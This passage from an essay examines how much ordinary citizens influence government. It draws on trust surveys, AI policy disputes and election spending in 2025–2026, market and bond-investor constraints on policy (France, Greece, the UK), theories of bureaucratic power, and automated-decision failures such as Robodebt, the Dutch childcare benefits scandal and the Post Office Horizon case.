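The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich democracies, regularly surveys trust in government. Its latest survey (OECD, 2026) found that 68 per cent of people across 33 countries believe voting influences what the government does, but only 31 per cent believe that people like them have a say. Both beliefs can be correct, because a single voter has little influence even where voters together have a lot.

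The belief that one has no say also persists. OECD's *Socioeconomic conditions, political agency and trust* (2026), which covers 19 countries over time, found that 31 per cent of people felt they had a say in 2021 and 2023, and 32 per cent in 2025. Pew Research Center's *Representative Democracy Remains a Popular Ideal* similarly found that a median of 74 per cent across 24 countries thought elected officials did not care what people like them think.

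American answers to a slightly different question change much faster. In July 2023, 20 per cent of Americans thought that voting by people like them could affect the country's direction a lot. Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 183* (2026) shows that the figure rose to 40 per cent in October 2024, a month before a presidential election, and then fell to 34 per cent in November 2025. Voters' real power is unlikely to have doubled in fifteen months, so the election campaign probably reminded people of the power they already had.

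People also feel more influential when their side is in office. Smith, Cooperman and Deane (2026) report in *On the Country's 250th Anniversary* that 15 per cent of Republicans thought their side was winning more often than losing in the last year of Joe Biden's presidency, compared with 60 per cent after the first year of Donald Trump's second term. In the OECD's data, 38 per cent of people who voted for a governing party felt they had a say, compared with 25 per cent of others. Most people who voted for a governing party still did not feel they had a say, so electoral defeat cannot be the main reason people feel they lack influence.

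A better explanation is that influence is hard to notice. A Brazilian mother who saw a doctor more often during pregnancy could not have known that a voting machine was part of the reason. Few people can compare their state's laws with those of thirty years ago and work out how much public opinion contributed to the changes. Coincidental representation can also mislead people, by making them overestimate their influence.

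Americans' pessimism about how often government follows majority opinion may not be greatly exaggerated. The Program for Public Consultation's *Americans on the U.S. at 250* asked how often officials make the same decision as the majority would, and the average guess was 41 per cent of the time. Lax and Phillips found that state policy matched majority opinion about half the time. The two figures measure different things, so the comparison is only suggestive.

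Feeling powerless can also make people powerless. In a survey with Gallup, the Kettering Foundation (2026) found that a third of American adults think ordinary citizens have very little or almost no power to create change in the nation. Among people who often attend community events, 56 per cent believed that ordinary citizens can create change, compared with 26 per cent of those who never attend. Taking part may make people feel more powerful, or people who already feel powerful may be more likely to take part. If the second explanation is even partly true, people who wrongly believe they have no influence will use less of what they have.

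### AI policy in 2025 and 2026

AI policy is a useful current case because public opinion is fairly clear and large companies have a lot at stake. In the November 2025 Pew survey, 58 per cent of Americans thought more use of AI in daily life was bad for society, up from 52 per cent in April 2024, and only 19 per cent thought it was good. Gallup found in spring 2025 that 80 per cent wanted the government to keep rules on AI safety and data security even if this slowed development.

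These answers are not a mandate for any particular law. In the same Pew survey, only 24 per cent of Americans thought government regulation of business does more good than harm. A person can dislike AI and want safety rules in general, but still oppose most of the rules a legislature is likely to write.

**State laws.** The public's clearest success came in July 2025, when the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. But governors and state attorneys general from both parties had also opposed the ban, partly to protect their own powers, so senators might have voted the same way without public pressure.

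Supporters of a ban on state AI laws kept trying. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge these laws in court. The privacy group EPIC has contested every federal attempt to override them since then (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). In June 2026 two members of the House, one from each party, proposed another bill. It would have barred state laws on AI development for three years and required audits of the leading AI companies twice a year (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). House Democrats rejected it within hours (Tech Times, *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years*, 2026).

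Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to survive the 2026 midterm elections but thinks the new Congress could pass a federal standard. That standard could give the public more protection than state laws do, or less, depending on what it requires and which state laws it replaces.

Residents have won some local disputes over data centres, which use a lot of electricity and sometimes a lot of water. In August 2025 the city council of Tucson, Arizona, unanimously rejected a large project after crowds of residents objected at public meetings. But the council had power only over what happened within the city and what services the city provided, and the developer then pursued the project on land outside the city.

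The two largest American school districts restricted students' use of generative AI in September 2026. Education Week reported in *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything. Can School Districts Really Ban It?* that New York City had banned it in elementary and middle schools and that Los Angeles had announced a moratorium for all students. Both decisions are consistent with the public's unease about AI in daily life, so they count as wins in terms of congruence. This doesn't show that public pressure caused them, since officials may have had their own doubts about how AI affects learning.

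The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on providers of high-risk systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan. The first of these duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed them to December 2027, and others to August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in July 2026 in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. Supporters of the delay argued that companies did not yet have the technical standards they needed to comply. The delay is a loss for people who wanted these protections soon, but it may be temporary, since the duties still have a start date.

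The same amendment banned AI apps that make fake nude images of people, starting in December 2026. Few businesses would publicly defend such apps, but the high-risk duties would have cost many firms money. This difference is consistent with public opinion mattering most when organised opposition is weak, though one amendment is little evidence for a general rule.

AI companies and investors also tried to influence who would write the laws by giving to super PACs, groups that can spend unlimited amounts on American elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. The two largest AI networks were Leading the Future, with large contributions linked to OpenAI, and Public First, which favours regulation. Together they spent $50.7 million in the midterm primaries, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). Of this, $21.3 million was spent supporting or opposing one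 congressional candidate, Alex Bores, who had written an AI regulation bill in the New York legislature and who lost in June.

His defeat is the strongest evidence for the power of industry money in these elections, but it is hard to know how he would have done without the spending against him. That spending may have mattered more outside his district, because a legislator elsewhere who was considering a similar bill now had reason to expect an expensive campaign against her. If she dropped the idea for that reason, the industry would have won without a vote, which is the kind of agenda control Bachrach and Baratz described.

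In the general election, cryptocurrency and AI super PACs backed the losing side in nine of the twelve competitive races that had a result by the next morning, according to White (2026) in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*. The groups spent $74.7 million on the losing side of these races and $28.3 million on the winning side. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that most of the Republicans whom AI super PACs supported also lost.

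But White's totals mostly reflect cryptocurrency money. In *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, Sledge (2026) found that only 5 per cent of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October. By then, a bipartisan backlash against AI had led the groups to change tactics. If they held back because their support might hurt a candidate, public opinion had limited the influence of their money before anyone voted. Public opinion may also have encouraged secrecy, since Leading the Future sent more than $30 million through new Delaware corporations.

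The results do not show that voters were choosing AI policy. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, argues that opposition to data centres helped to decide important races, but Democrats won control of Congress in an election about many other things, and Republicans backed by AI money might have lost anyway. Most of the races in White's full count were for safe seats, where donors gain little by changing the result but may gain the winner's goodwill. If those winners later vote as the donors want, the donors will have gained more than the election losses suggest. The midterms remain an undecided case until the new Congress acts.

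**A lawsuit to halt development.** The most ambitious attempt to restrict AI is also unresolved. On November 12, 2026, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division to stop them from developing more advanced models, according to Claims Journal's report that month, *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development*. The suit relies on California's laws against unfair business practices, and a judge must decide what those laws allow, whatever most people want. Even a victory would therefore be weak evidence of the public's power, but it would be some evidence that a few organisations can use existing law to challenge some of the world's largest companies.

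The public has done better on AI policy than Gilens and Page's findings might suggest, but there are too few cases to settle how much influence people have in general. If the public had won three of five settled disputes, a 95 per cent confidence interval for its long-run success rate would run from about 15 to 95 per cent. That interval also assumes the disputes were a random sample, whereas these are disputes that made the news, which tends to leave out the technical provisions that lobbyists win quietly.

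The public may also be unusually likely to get its way on AI, because many people care about it, companies disagree about how much regulation they want, and affluent people may share ordinary people's worries. If affluent people do share them, some of the public's wins are coincidental. Miller and Fujiwara could compare places where a group had gained votes with places where it had not yet. Nobody can do this for AI policy, but researchers could eventually compare American states where opinions of AI differ, as Caughey and Warshaw did for policy as a whole. States have been passing AI laws for only a few years, too short a time to detect a response that may take decades.

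## How markets limit what voters can choose

Some policies never reach a pollster or a legislature because politicians expect them to harm the economy. Farrelly (2007), in *Lindblom on The Market As Prison*, gives the example of doubling the minimum wage overnight. Some voters might like the idea, but no party would do it. Farrelly is summarising a 1982 article by the American political scientist Charles Lindblom, who argued that markets imprison policymaking. A government can order people to pay tax, but in a market economy it cannot order them to invest or hire, so it has to keep investing and hiring worthwhile for them.

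### How a reform loses its support

Suppose a company plans a factory that should earn 9 per cent a year, while its best alternative, perhaps in another country, would earn 7 per cent. A new labour law cuts the factory's expected return to 6 per cent, so the company drops the plan. Its managers may not object to the law, and they need not coordinate with other companies. But if thousands of companies make similar calculations, unemployment rises and tax revenue falls. Voters, including some who wanted the law, blame the government for the slump, and the government backs down. Lindblom called this an automatic punishment, since it hurts the government as much as deliberate retaliation would without anyone having to organise it.

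Politicians who foresee all this leave the law out of their manifestos. This closely resembles the agenda control that Bachrach and Baratz described, except that no factory owner has to make a threat, although some business leaders do. Good Authority, a political science site, cites Jacob Wallenberg, Sweden's leading industrialist, who warned before an election of "entrepreneurs leaving the country or electing to do other things". Such warnings are easy to make and hard for a government to verify, so fear of lost investment may limit policy more than the actual losses would.

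A government's retreat from its programme can take several years. Block (1987), in *Revising state theory*, describes how it unfolds after voters elect a left-wing government that wants to redistribute income. Currency traders expect higher inflation and sell the country's currency. Companies raise prices to protect their profits, so inflation does rise, the trade balance worsens, and savers move money abroad. The government can then give up its programme or impose controls on prices, imports and foreign exchange. If it chooses controls, business owners lose confidence and stop investing, and unemployment and shortages destroy the government's popularity. Investors therefore have what Block calls a veto, although each is thinking only about profit.

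Block had Chile under Salvador Allende in mind, among other cases. Chile is a poor test, because the United States worked to damage its economy and the army overthrew Allende in 1973. France is a clearer test. François Mitterrand's government took office in 1981, raised the minimum wage, nationalised banks and large companies, and increased spending. Pressure on the franc led to three devaluations by March 1983 and a turn to austerity. But the government kept much of its programme, including the fifth week of paid holiday, the 39-hour working week and retirement at 60.

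### Taxes that leave investment alone

Przeworski and Wallerstein (1988), in *Structural Dependence of the State on Capital*, used a formal model to conclude that, once the right taxes and transfers are in place, almost any division of consumption between workers and owners is compatible with continued investment. Both Marxist and neoclassical theorists had held that every transfer from owners to workers reduces investment, which would leave governments able to do little about inequality. In the model, investment does fall while owners are waiting for the new taxes to take effect.

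In a simplified example, an owner has £100 of profit, which she can spend now or invest for a year at 10 per cent.

| Tax | She can spend now | Or spend next year | Reward for waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | £100 | £110 | 10% |
| 20% on all profits | £80 | £86.40 | 8% |
| 20% on what owners spend | £80 | £88 | 10% |
| 20% on what owners spend, from next year | £100 | £88 | −12% |

A tax on all profits makes investment less attractive because it takes part of the return. A tax on owners' personal spending does not change the reward for investing, because it reduces what an owner can spend this year and next year by the same proportion. If an investment returns 10 per cent, an owner who waits a year can still spend 10 per cent more, even if the government taxes her spending at 50 per cent and gives the money to workers. But if she expects the tax to start next year, she does better to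 spend her profit now.

A surprise tax would avoid the problem, but in a democracy parties announce their plans during a campaign and then debate them in a legislature, often for a year or more. This openness makes redistribution more costly. The cost is temporary, and a government that survives the transition can have both the transfer and the investment, provided owners stay. The example ignores that owners who move abroad and spend their profits there may escape the tax.

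### What bond investors look at

Governments depend on investors more directly when they borrow. A government bond usually pays fixed sums, so when its price falls, its yield (the annual return to a new buyer) rises. The government then has to offer a similar return on new debt. In 1983 the economist Ed Yardeni predicted that if governments would not regulate the economy, "vigilantes in the credit markets" would run it.

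For *Room to Move* (2000), the political scientist Layna Mosley interviewed investors and analysed interest rates in rich democracies. She found that bond investors reacted strongly to a few broad indicators, above all inflation, but mostly ignored how a government raised its money and what it spent the money on. People who hold the bonds of dozens of countries can't follow each one in detail, so they watch the figures that affect what their bonds will be worth. In a shorter version, *Governments and the Markets*, Mosley calls this influence "strong but narrow" and adds that investors constrain developing countries more broadly. OMFIF's *The devils we forgot to model* (2026) similarly describes investors as weighing a country's prospects only so far as they affect repayment.

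Rich democracies use this freedom very differently. Public spending is well over half of GDP in France and under two-fifths in the United States, although both governments borrow from the same international investors.

But what investors watch can change. Barta, Baccaro and Johnston (2022), in *Signaling Virtue or Vulnerability?*, compared bond yields in 23 developed countries from 1980 to 2017. Until the mid-2000s, public debt and social security spending had almost no effect on yields. After that, investors demanded significantly higher yields from monetary union members with more debt or higher social security spending. Countries with floating currencies faced a similar penalty only temporarily, around the financial crisis. Barta and colleagues reason that a country with its own currency can let it fall in a slump, which helps exporters, while a euro member can restore its solvency only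 by cutting spending. The room to move that Mosley describes therefore depends partly on earlier decisions about currency.

### Greece in 2015

On 25 January 2015 the left-wing party Syriza won 149 of the 300 seats in the Greek parliament after promising to end austerity. The yield on ten-year Greek bonds rose from below 6 per cent the previous September to about 12 per cent in April. At the end of June, with talks about further loans deadlocked, Prime Minister Alexis Tsipras called a referendum on the creditors' terms. Greeks were already withdrawing their savings. On 28 June the European Central Bank refused to raise its limit on emergency loans to Greek banks, and the government closed the banks and restricted cash withdrawals to €60 a day. On 5 July, 61 per cent of voters rejected the terms. Eight days later Tsipras accepted a deal that was at least as strict, and parliament approved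 the first measures by 229 votes to 64.

Bond yields limited Greek voters' choices less than they seem to have, because by 2015 Greece owed most of its debt to other eurozone governments, their rescue funds, the European Central Bank and the International Monetary Fund. It paid about 4 per cent of GDP in interest on a debt of nearly 180 per cent of GDP, an average rate of little more than 2 per cent. The 12 per cent yield on its bonds was what private investors would have charged, but Greece was hardly borrowing from them.

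An ordinary budget limit explains part of the outcome. Greek taxes roughly covered public spending before interest, but Greece could not repay the loans that were falling due, so somebody had to lend it the money or accept a default. The rest was decided by the creditors, identifiable institutions that met, bargained and set conditions, and could have offered easier ones. The creditors that prevailed over Greek voters included several elected governments that answered to their own voters. Germany's parliament, for example, had to approve new loan talks, and did so by 439 votes to 119.

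Most Greeks also told pollsters that they wanted to keep the euro. The government could have rejected the terms and issued its own currency, but nobody could estimate the cost well. The referendum asked voters whether to accept the terms, but not whether they would leave the euro to avoid them. In September they re-elected Tsipras, who had by then signed the new loan agreement.

### The United Kingdom in September 2022

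The British government had its own currency and central bank, and borrowed in pounds. On 23 September 2022 Liz Truss's new government announced about £45 billion a year of tax cuts, mostly without saying how it would pay for them and without the usual independent forecast. Inflation was already around 10 per cent. The yield on 30-year government bonds, known as gilts, rose from about 3.8 per cent on 22 September to about 5 per cent on 27 September. The next day the Bank of England promised to buy gilts, and the yield fell by about a percentage point within hours. The government dropped one tax cut on 3 October and most of the others by 17 October. Truss announced her resignation on 20 October.

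In Britain in 2022, private investors forced the government to change course without any committee of creditors setting terms. But investors' view of the budget was only part of the reason that gilts, the government's bonds, lost value. Many pension funds had used borrowed money to hold gilts. When gilt prices fell, their lenders demanded cash, so the funds sold gilts to raise it, which pushed prices down further. Bank of England researchers later attributed at least half of the fall in prices to such forced sales. In October 2023 the 30-year yield passed 5 per cent again, under a more cautious government, and no comparable crisis followed. The yield had risen more slowly this time, which gave the funds time to adjust, and they held more cash by then.

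It is also doubtful that investors overrode the voters. About 81,000 members of the Conservative Party had chosen Truss as leader. Her government's new budget proposed to abolish the top rate of income tax, which the party's manifesto at the last general election had not promised, and polls suggested that most of the public thought the budget unfair. The investors' reaction probably moved policy closer to majority opinion. It also stopped a tax cut for the highest earners, which is hard to explain if the limits markets set simply reflect the influence of the rich.

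The budget limit mattered in Britain too. A country that borrows in its own currency can always create the money to pay its debts, but doing so on a large scale when inflation is already 10 per cent would make inflation worse. The Bank of England therefore bought gilts for only two and a half weeks. A government with a credible forecast might well have got smaller or slower tax cuts through, which fits Mosley's finding. Investors objected to the amount of borrowing at a time of high inflation, and a spending programme of the same size could have met the same objection.

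### Domination without a ruler

No investor chose the fall in gilt prices, and philosophers disagree about whether a system with no ruler can dominate people or only limit their options. Philip Pettit is a leading defender of the republican idea that freedom means not living at somebody else's mercy. He argues that only an agent can dominate, meaning a person or organised group who could interfere in another's choices at will. A market is not an agent in this sense, and Pettit says a property system that arose from people's unplanned adjustments is like the natural environment, which can leave people with few options without dominating them.

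Some republicans go further and argue that markets protect people from domination. Taylor (2013), in *Market Freedom as Antipower*, notes that Pettit approves of Adam Smith's belief that the market could "reduce dependency and domination". Workers with twenty possible employers can leave a bad one, so they don't have to please their employer the way a servant with only one possible master does.

William Clare Roberts defends the opposite view in *Marx's Inferno* (2017), which reads Marx's *Capital* as a work of republican political theory. People who must sell something in order to live depend on the choices of many strangers, whom they cannot question or hold to account. Roberts considers this a form of domination, and he thinks capitalists are subject to it too. Marx mentions 26 pottery firms, including Wedgwood, that petitioned in 1863 for a law limiting children's working hours because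 competition prevented them from doing so voluntarily. A worker with twenty possible employers could leave any of these firms and find the same hours at the next.

Pettit's requirement distinguishes Greece from Britain. The European Central Bank's governing council could have raised its lending limit on 28 June and chose not to, so Greeks had somebody to appeal to and blame. No single pension fund could have rescued or sunk the British budget. But voters lose influence when their options shrink, even if nobody else gains it, so the existing-politics view does not depend on Roberts being right about the word "domination". It does depend on markets taking influence away from people in general, which is harder to establish because people's own choices produce the prices.

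Friedrich Hayek's essay "The Use of Knowledge in Society" (1945) is the classic statement of this reply. If a source of tin dries up, or somebody finds a new use for the metal, the price rises, and thousands of manufacturers use less tin without knowing which has happened. No planner could gather what each manufacturer knows about how easily it can do without tin. Everyone who buys tin, or decides not to, moves the price slightly, so the price that limits each buyer also reflects the choices of all the others. Hayek accepted that people in a market submit to forces nobody controls, but he thought the alternative was to submit to the arbitrary power of other people.

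Prices also give some influence to people who would lose every vote. Vegetarians are a small minority in most countries, but shops stock food for them because they buy it. Satz (2023), in *Democracy & “Noxious” Markets*, credits markets with helping people cooperate when they disagree about how to live, though she wants democracy to temper markets.

Consumers' influence on markets is very unequal because it depends on money. A household that spends £200,000 a year affects prices about as much as ten households that spend £20,000 each. Consumers' influence is also limited to what they can buy. A Victorian woman who bought a Wedgwood cup influenced how many cups the firm made, but buying cups could not express a wish that no pottery should employ children. That required a law, and she could not vote.

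### Who makes the rules

Parliament extended its factory laws to the potteries in 1864. No firm could escape the competition alone, but a law that applied to all of them changed what they competed over. In his earlier book *Politics and Markets*, Lindblom held that markets exist only under the protection of political authority, according to a review in The New York Review of Books. According to Duck of Minerva's *The Structural Power of Business*, he considered the system still largely pluralist, rather than simply ruled by business, because governments also controlled things that business needed. First Things' *State and Market* quotes a later book in which he called the modern economy "a governed market system".

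Governments have also changed the rules that give investors their veto. Britain restricted the movement of money abroad from 1939 to 1979, and the 1944 Bretton Woods monetary agreement explicitly allowed such controls. The controls made it harder for investors to move money out during the decades when European countries built much of their welfare states. They did not remove the pressure altogether, and Harold Wilson's government still had to devalue the pound in 1967. Block notes that investors' veto is weakest during wars, deep depressions and post-war reconstruction, and that states have expanded most at such times.

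Smaller countries have made their own choices about capital flows. The Loop's *Who the welfare state protects shapes a country’s financial openness* reports that Chile has repeatedly used capital controls, while Uruguay has combined one of Latin America's broadest welfare systems with free movement of capital since the 1990s.

The claim that impersonal systems already rule is therefore partly right. Investors, acting separately, punish high inflation, heavy borrowing and low expected profits, and governments of both left and right have abandoned programmes as a result. But these limits leave most policy questions open, and how tight they are depends on government decisions, such as whether to join a currency union, whom to borrow from and how freely money can cross the border.

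Investors can also anticipate changes to those rules. If a government spent a year debating capital controls in public, much of the money would leave before the vote. Governments therefore tend to act suddenly and at weekends. Greece announced its controls on a Sunday evening, and Richard Nixon ended the dollar's convertibility into gold in a Sunday broadcast in August 1971, so voters could judge both decisions only afterwards.

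## How bureaucracies and automated decisions escape public control

Officials carry out the laws that parliaments pass. Voters elect almost none of these officials, yet most people deal with the state through their decisions about taxes, benefits, permits and fines. The existing-politics view counts bureaucracies among the impersonal systems that already rule, and sociologists made much the same argument more than a century ago.

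### Why officials gain power

The German sociologist Max Weber, in *Bureaucracy*, traced officials' power to what they know. A tax office runs on written files and detailed rules that take years to learn. A minister who arrives after an election knows neither, which makes her a "dilettante facing the expert". Officials add to this advantage through secrecy, and Weber thought they naturally preferred a poorly informed parliament. They could defy even absolute monarchs. Prussian officials ignored Frederick the Great's decrees to abolish serfdom. Weber thought a constitutional king could often control officials better than an absolute one, because he could also learn what they were doing from public criticism.

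A working bureaucracy is also very hard to replace, because untrained people cannot easily take over if its specialist staff stop work. Weber called rule through such an organisation "practically indestructible". But he also observed that an occupying army need only replace the top officials, and the rest will carry on as before. Officials may therefore endanger citizens either by ignoring an elected government or by obeying a bad one.

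Weber also warned against assuming that a group has power because others need it. Slaves were indispensable wherever they did most of the work, but they were not powerful. The new-risk view relies heavily on the idea that rulers treat people tolerably because they need them, so its supporters have to explain why modern workers and taxpayers have done better than slaves.

Citizens can form parties and unions to control the state, but these organisations have officials too. *Oligarchy*, an extract from Robert Michels's 1911 book on political parties, describes the socialist parties and unions of his time, which were formally committed to equality but too large for their members to run directly. If each of 10,000 members spoke for one minute, a meeting would last almost seven days without a break. Some early English unions chose delegates by rotation or by lot, and Italian farm workers would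 not let a representative negotiate without written authority signed by every member.

As the work became more complicated, unions wanted officials who understood law and could write a good letter, and the German socialists opened a school to train them. Of its 141 students, 101 already worked for the movement or got a job in it straight after the course, and the other 40 went back to manual labour. Leaders came to know the organisation's business far better than its members did, and they used party discipline and the party press against challengers. Michels concluded that organisation always leads to oligarchy.

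Michels still thought it worthwhile to resist oligarchy. In a fable he retells, a dying peasant tells his sons that the field contains treasure. They never find it, but their digging improves the soil, and Michels thought the search for democracy had a similar effect. He expected better-educated members to control their leaders more closely. His law also has exceptions. In the 1950s Seymour Martin Lipset and his colleagues described an American printers' union in which two parties regularly voted each other out of office. But Michels's argument does qualify the point that voters are powerful when they act together, because whoever organises a bloc of ten thousand voters will usually have more say over its demands than the other members.

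### How well politicians control agencies

Political scientists treat the relation between a legislature and an agency as a principal-agent problem, in which a principal, such as Congress, delegates a task to an agent, such as a federal agency, but cannot monitor it perfectly (Magazinnik, *Introduction to the American Political Process*, 2020). Suppose an official saves $100 worth of effort by skipping a check, and auditors examine one case in fifty. The official has a financial reason to do the check only if the penalty for skipping it is more than $5,000. Congress could fund more audits, which is expensive, or allow harsher penalties, which would weaken the protections that keep politicians from firing officials at will.

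Congress can also wait for complaints. In 1984 the political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz compared this approach to relying on fire alarms instead of police patrols. Waiting takes legislators little effort, but it works only if the victims of a bad decision notice what has happened and know whom to tell.

Elected politicians do influence agencies. Wood and Waterman (1991), in *The Dynamics of Political Control of the Bureaucracy*, tracked the output of seven American agencies through the late Carter and early Reagan administrations and found that all seven responded to political control. Appointments had more effect than budgets or legislation, which fits Weber's remark about the occupying army. This is good evidence against the idea that bureaucracies act the same way whoever wins elections, but weaker evidence that ordinary people control them, because an agency that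 follows a president's appointees responds to the public only as much as the president does.

Making an agency do its job well seems to be harder. Ban and Hill (2025), in *Efficacy of Congressional Oversight*, studied improper payments, such as Medicare payments for treatment that a later audit found unnecessary. Both parties want fewer of these, so disagreement in Congress cannot explain why they continue. After a committee questioned an agency's officials about improper payments, the agency's rate fell in later years, but the average effect of a hearing was about a tenth of the 1 per cent annual reduction that the White House budget office has described as a success. Among programmes that had to audit their payments, the average rate rose from 4.0 per cent in 2005 to 5.9 per cent in 2021, despite scores of hearings and five new laws. Improper payments totalled $247 billion in the 2022 financial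 year.

Many of these payments result from fraud by applicants or from missing documents, so they do not show that officials defy Congress. Officials may also take more care because they know Congress could call a hearing at any time, an effect that Ban and Hill's estimate leaves out. Even so, their results suggest that politicians can set an agency's direction more easily than they can supervise millions of individual decisions.

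### From the official to the computer

Officials who decide individual cases have discretion, meaning they can judge how a rule applies. *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) traces what happened to this discretion when two Dutch public services, student grants and speeding fines, introduced computers.

Until the 1960s, the officials who awarded student grants knew most of their applicants and could consider almost anything. One department head saw a student arrive by car and decided he could pay for his own education. Officials sometimes gave a girl less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. The first computers only stored records and printed letters. Printing decisions by computer required standard categories, so the ministry standardised the assessments and then the information used in them. By the early 1980s, officials did little more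 than press a button to accept the computer's proposal. After a new law in 1986, they just typed in the forms. From the late 1990s, students increasingly entered their own details, and the agency was building a system to take income data directly from the tax authorities.

| Type of bureaucracy | Who decides on a grant | Who has discretion | How a student can object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Street-level | An official | The official, subject to a superior's signature | By talking to the official, often before the decision |
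| Screen-level | A computer, with an official at the keyboard | Mostly the people who write the rules and the software | By formal objection, after the decision |
| System-level | A computer alone | The system's designers and legal staff | By formal objection, after the decision |

Speeding fines changed more abruptly. In the 1980s a driver could explain herself to the police officer who stopped her, who might let her off with a warning. If she refused to pay, a prosecutor and then a judge would look at the circumstances before anybody could force her to. In 1990 the government moved most traffic offences from criminal to administrative law. Now a camera photographs the number plate and a computer mails a fixed fine. The driver can appeal to the prosecutor, who is the first person to consider the case, but few drivers do. At first the letters did not include the collection agency's telephone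 number. The new law also stopped prosecutors from reducing a fine if a road sign was missing.

These changes also removed some arbitrary power, because a decision could no longer depend on whether an official saw someone arrive by car. Bovens and Zouridis cite research on similar agencies, which found that decisions were more likely to be legally sound when software supported the whole assessment. Most errors occurred where the software covered only part of the assessment and officials relied on it too much.

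But designers still have to interpret the law. When they turn a phrase such as "travel expenses" into a formula, they decide what it means for every applicant at once. The designers of the Dutch grant system did this, and an administrative court later rejected their interpretation. A mistaken formula harms everybody whose circumstances it gets wrong, rather than only the people who deal with one unfair official. Bovens and Zouridis therefore wanted parliaments to review these systems and wanted agencies to publish their decision rules. They also recommended hardship clauses, which let officials depart from a rule when its result is plainly unjust.

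### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme was meant to find people who had earned more than they reported while on benefits. Claimants had to report their income every fortnight, but the government checked these reports against yearly tax office figures averaged across the year, as Information Age explains. Suppose a woman earned A$2,000 a fortnight for six months, then lost her job and truthfully reported no income for the next six. Averaging gives her A$1,000 in every fortnight of the year, so she seems to have hidden A$1,000 a fortnight while on benefits. She then had to prove that she had not, sometimes with payslips from several years earlier. Staff had previously investigated about 20,000 such discrepancies a year, and at its peak the automated scheme started about that many cases every week.

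Robodebt ran from July 2015 to November 2019 and produced A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to the trade publication Mortgage Business. The New Daily (2023) reports that the government wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 of the scheme's victims.

The member of parliament Andrew Wilkie (2023) recalls warning ministers and the ombudsman as early as 2016, after distressed constituents contacted him. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that the scheme continued even though tribunals repeatedly rejected income averaging. These first-level decisions set no precedent and the tribunal did not publish them, so the department could cancel the debt of each person who won and continue the scheme for everyone else. Legal aid lawyers then took a case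 to the Federal Court. The government conceded in November 2019, and the court declared the debt unlawful.

Voters played a smaller part. They re-elected the government in May 2019, while the scheme was still running, and voted it out three years later. The new government set up the royal commission it had promised at the election, according to the Australian Government's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. The commission heard that officials had ignored advice about whether the scheme was legal. In June 2026, a court approved a further settlement for victims, the largest in an Australian class action. The scheme has cost the government more than A$2.4 billion, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026).

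### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters between about 2005 and 2019. The government has since recognised more than 40,000 of them as victims. Childcare benefit covered most of a family's childcare costs, and parents paid the rest. A mother who had received €10,000 but could not prove that she had paid a few hundred euros of her share might have to repay all of it. From 2013 the authority also used a program that learned from past cases to select applications for closer checks. The program treated not having Dutch nationality as a sign of risk.

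Courts protected these parents less well than they eventually protected Australians. The Netherlands' highest administrative court upheld the all-or-nothing repayments for years and changed its position only in October 2019. The law had no hardship clause until 2020, eighteen years after Bovens and Zouridis recommended such clauses there. A lawyer, Eva González Pérez, contributed much to the parents' success by noticing that many of her clients had the same problem. The national ombudsman criticised the authority in 2017. Journalists at the newspaper Trouw and the broadcaster RTL, working alongside two persistent members of parliament, then uncovered the extent of the problem.

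A parliamentary inquiry described the affair as an unprecedented injustice, and the government resigned in January 2021. An election was already due two months later, and Prime Minister Mark Rutte's party again came first. Victims are entitled to at least €30,000 each, but many have waited years for a full settlement.

### Horizon

The British Post Office case lasted longest. From 1999 the state-owned company gave its branches an accounting system called Horizon, made by Fujitsu. Software errors made it look as though money was missing. The Post Office demanded the money from the self-employed subpostmasters who ran the branches, and prosecuted many of them for theft or false accounting. Courts convicted more than 900 people in cases based on Horizon data, most of them between 1999 and 2015, and some went to prison. Many others lost their savings or businesses without going to court, so about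 10,000 people may be eligible for compensation.

Horizon supplied evidence that prosecutors and courts believed, whereas the Dutch and Australian programs made decisions about people. English courts presume that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence otherwise. Subpostmasters could hardly find such evidence, because only the Post Office and Fujitsu could inspect the system. The Post Office also told many subpostmasters that nobody else had reported problems.

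The magazine Computer Weekly published the stories of seven subpostmasters in 2009. One of them, Alan Bates, helped organise a group lawsuit by 555 people, and in December 2019 a High Court judge found that errors in Horizon could have caused the shortfalls. The Court of Appeal overturned 39 convictions in April 2021, but by the end of 2023 courts had dealt with only about a tenth of all the convictions. In January 2024 a television drama about Bates made the case a national scandal. Less than five months later, Parliament passed a law that cancelled most of the remaining convictions at once.

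### What the failures have in common

Supporters of the existing-politics view can point out that none of the three cases needed advanced AI. Robodebt mostly divided people's annual income by 26 to estimate what they earned each fortnight, and Horizon was accounting software. Ministers and managers chose the systems, then defended them against people who had little money for lawyers.

But the victims did eventually win, which would be surprising if impersonal systems really ruled. It took about two years in the Netherlands, from the ombudsman's report to the court's change of position; about three in Australia, from Wilkie's warnings to the Federal Court ruling; and about twelve in Britain, from the Computer Weekly article to the main appeal ruling. Elections had little to do with any of these rulings. The victims needed somebody, such as a lawyer, a journalist or another subpostmaster, who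 could see that many separate complaints had the same cause. We know about these cases because somebody saw the connection, so we can't use them to estimate how often such connections are missed.

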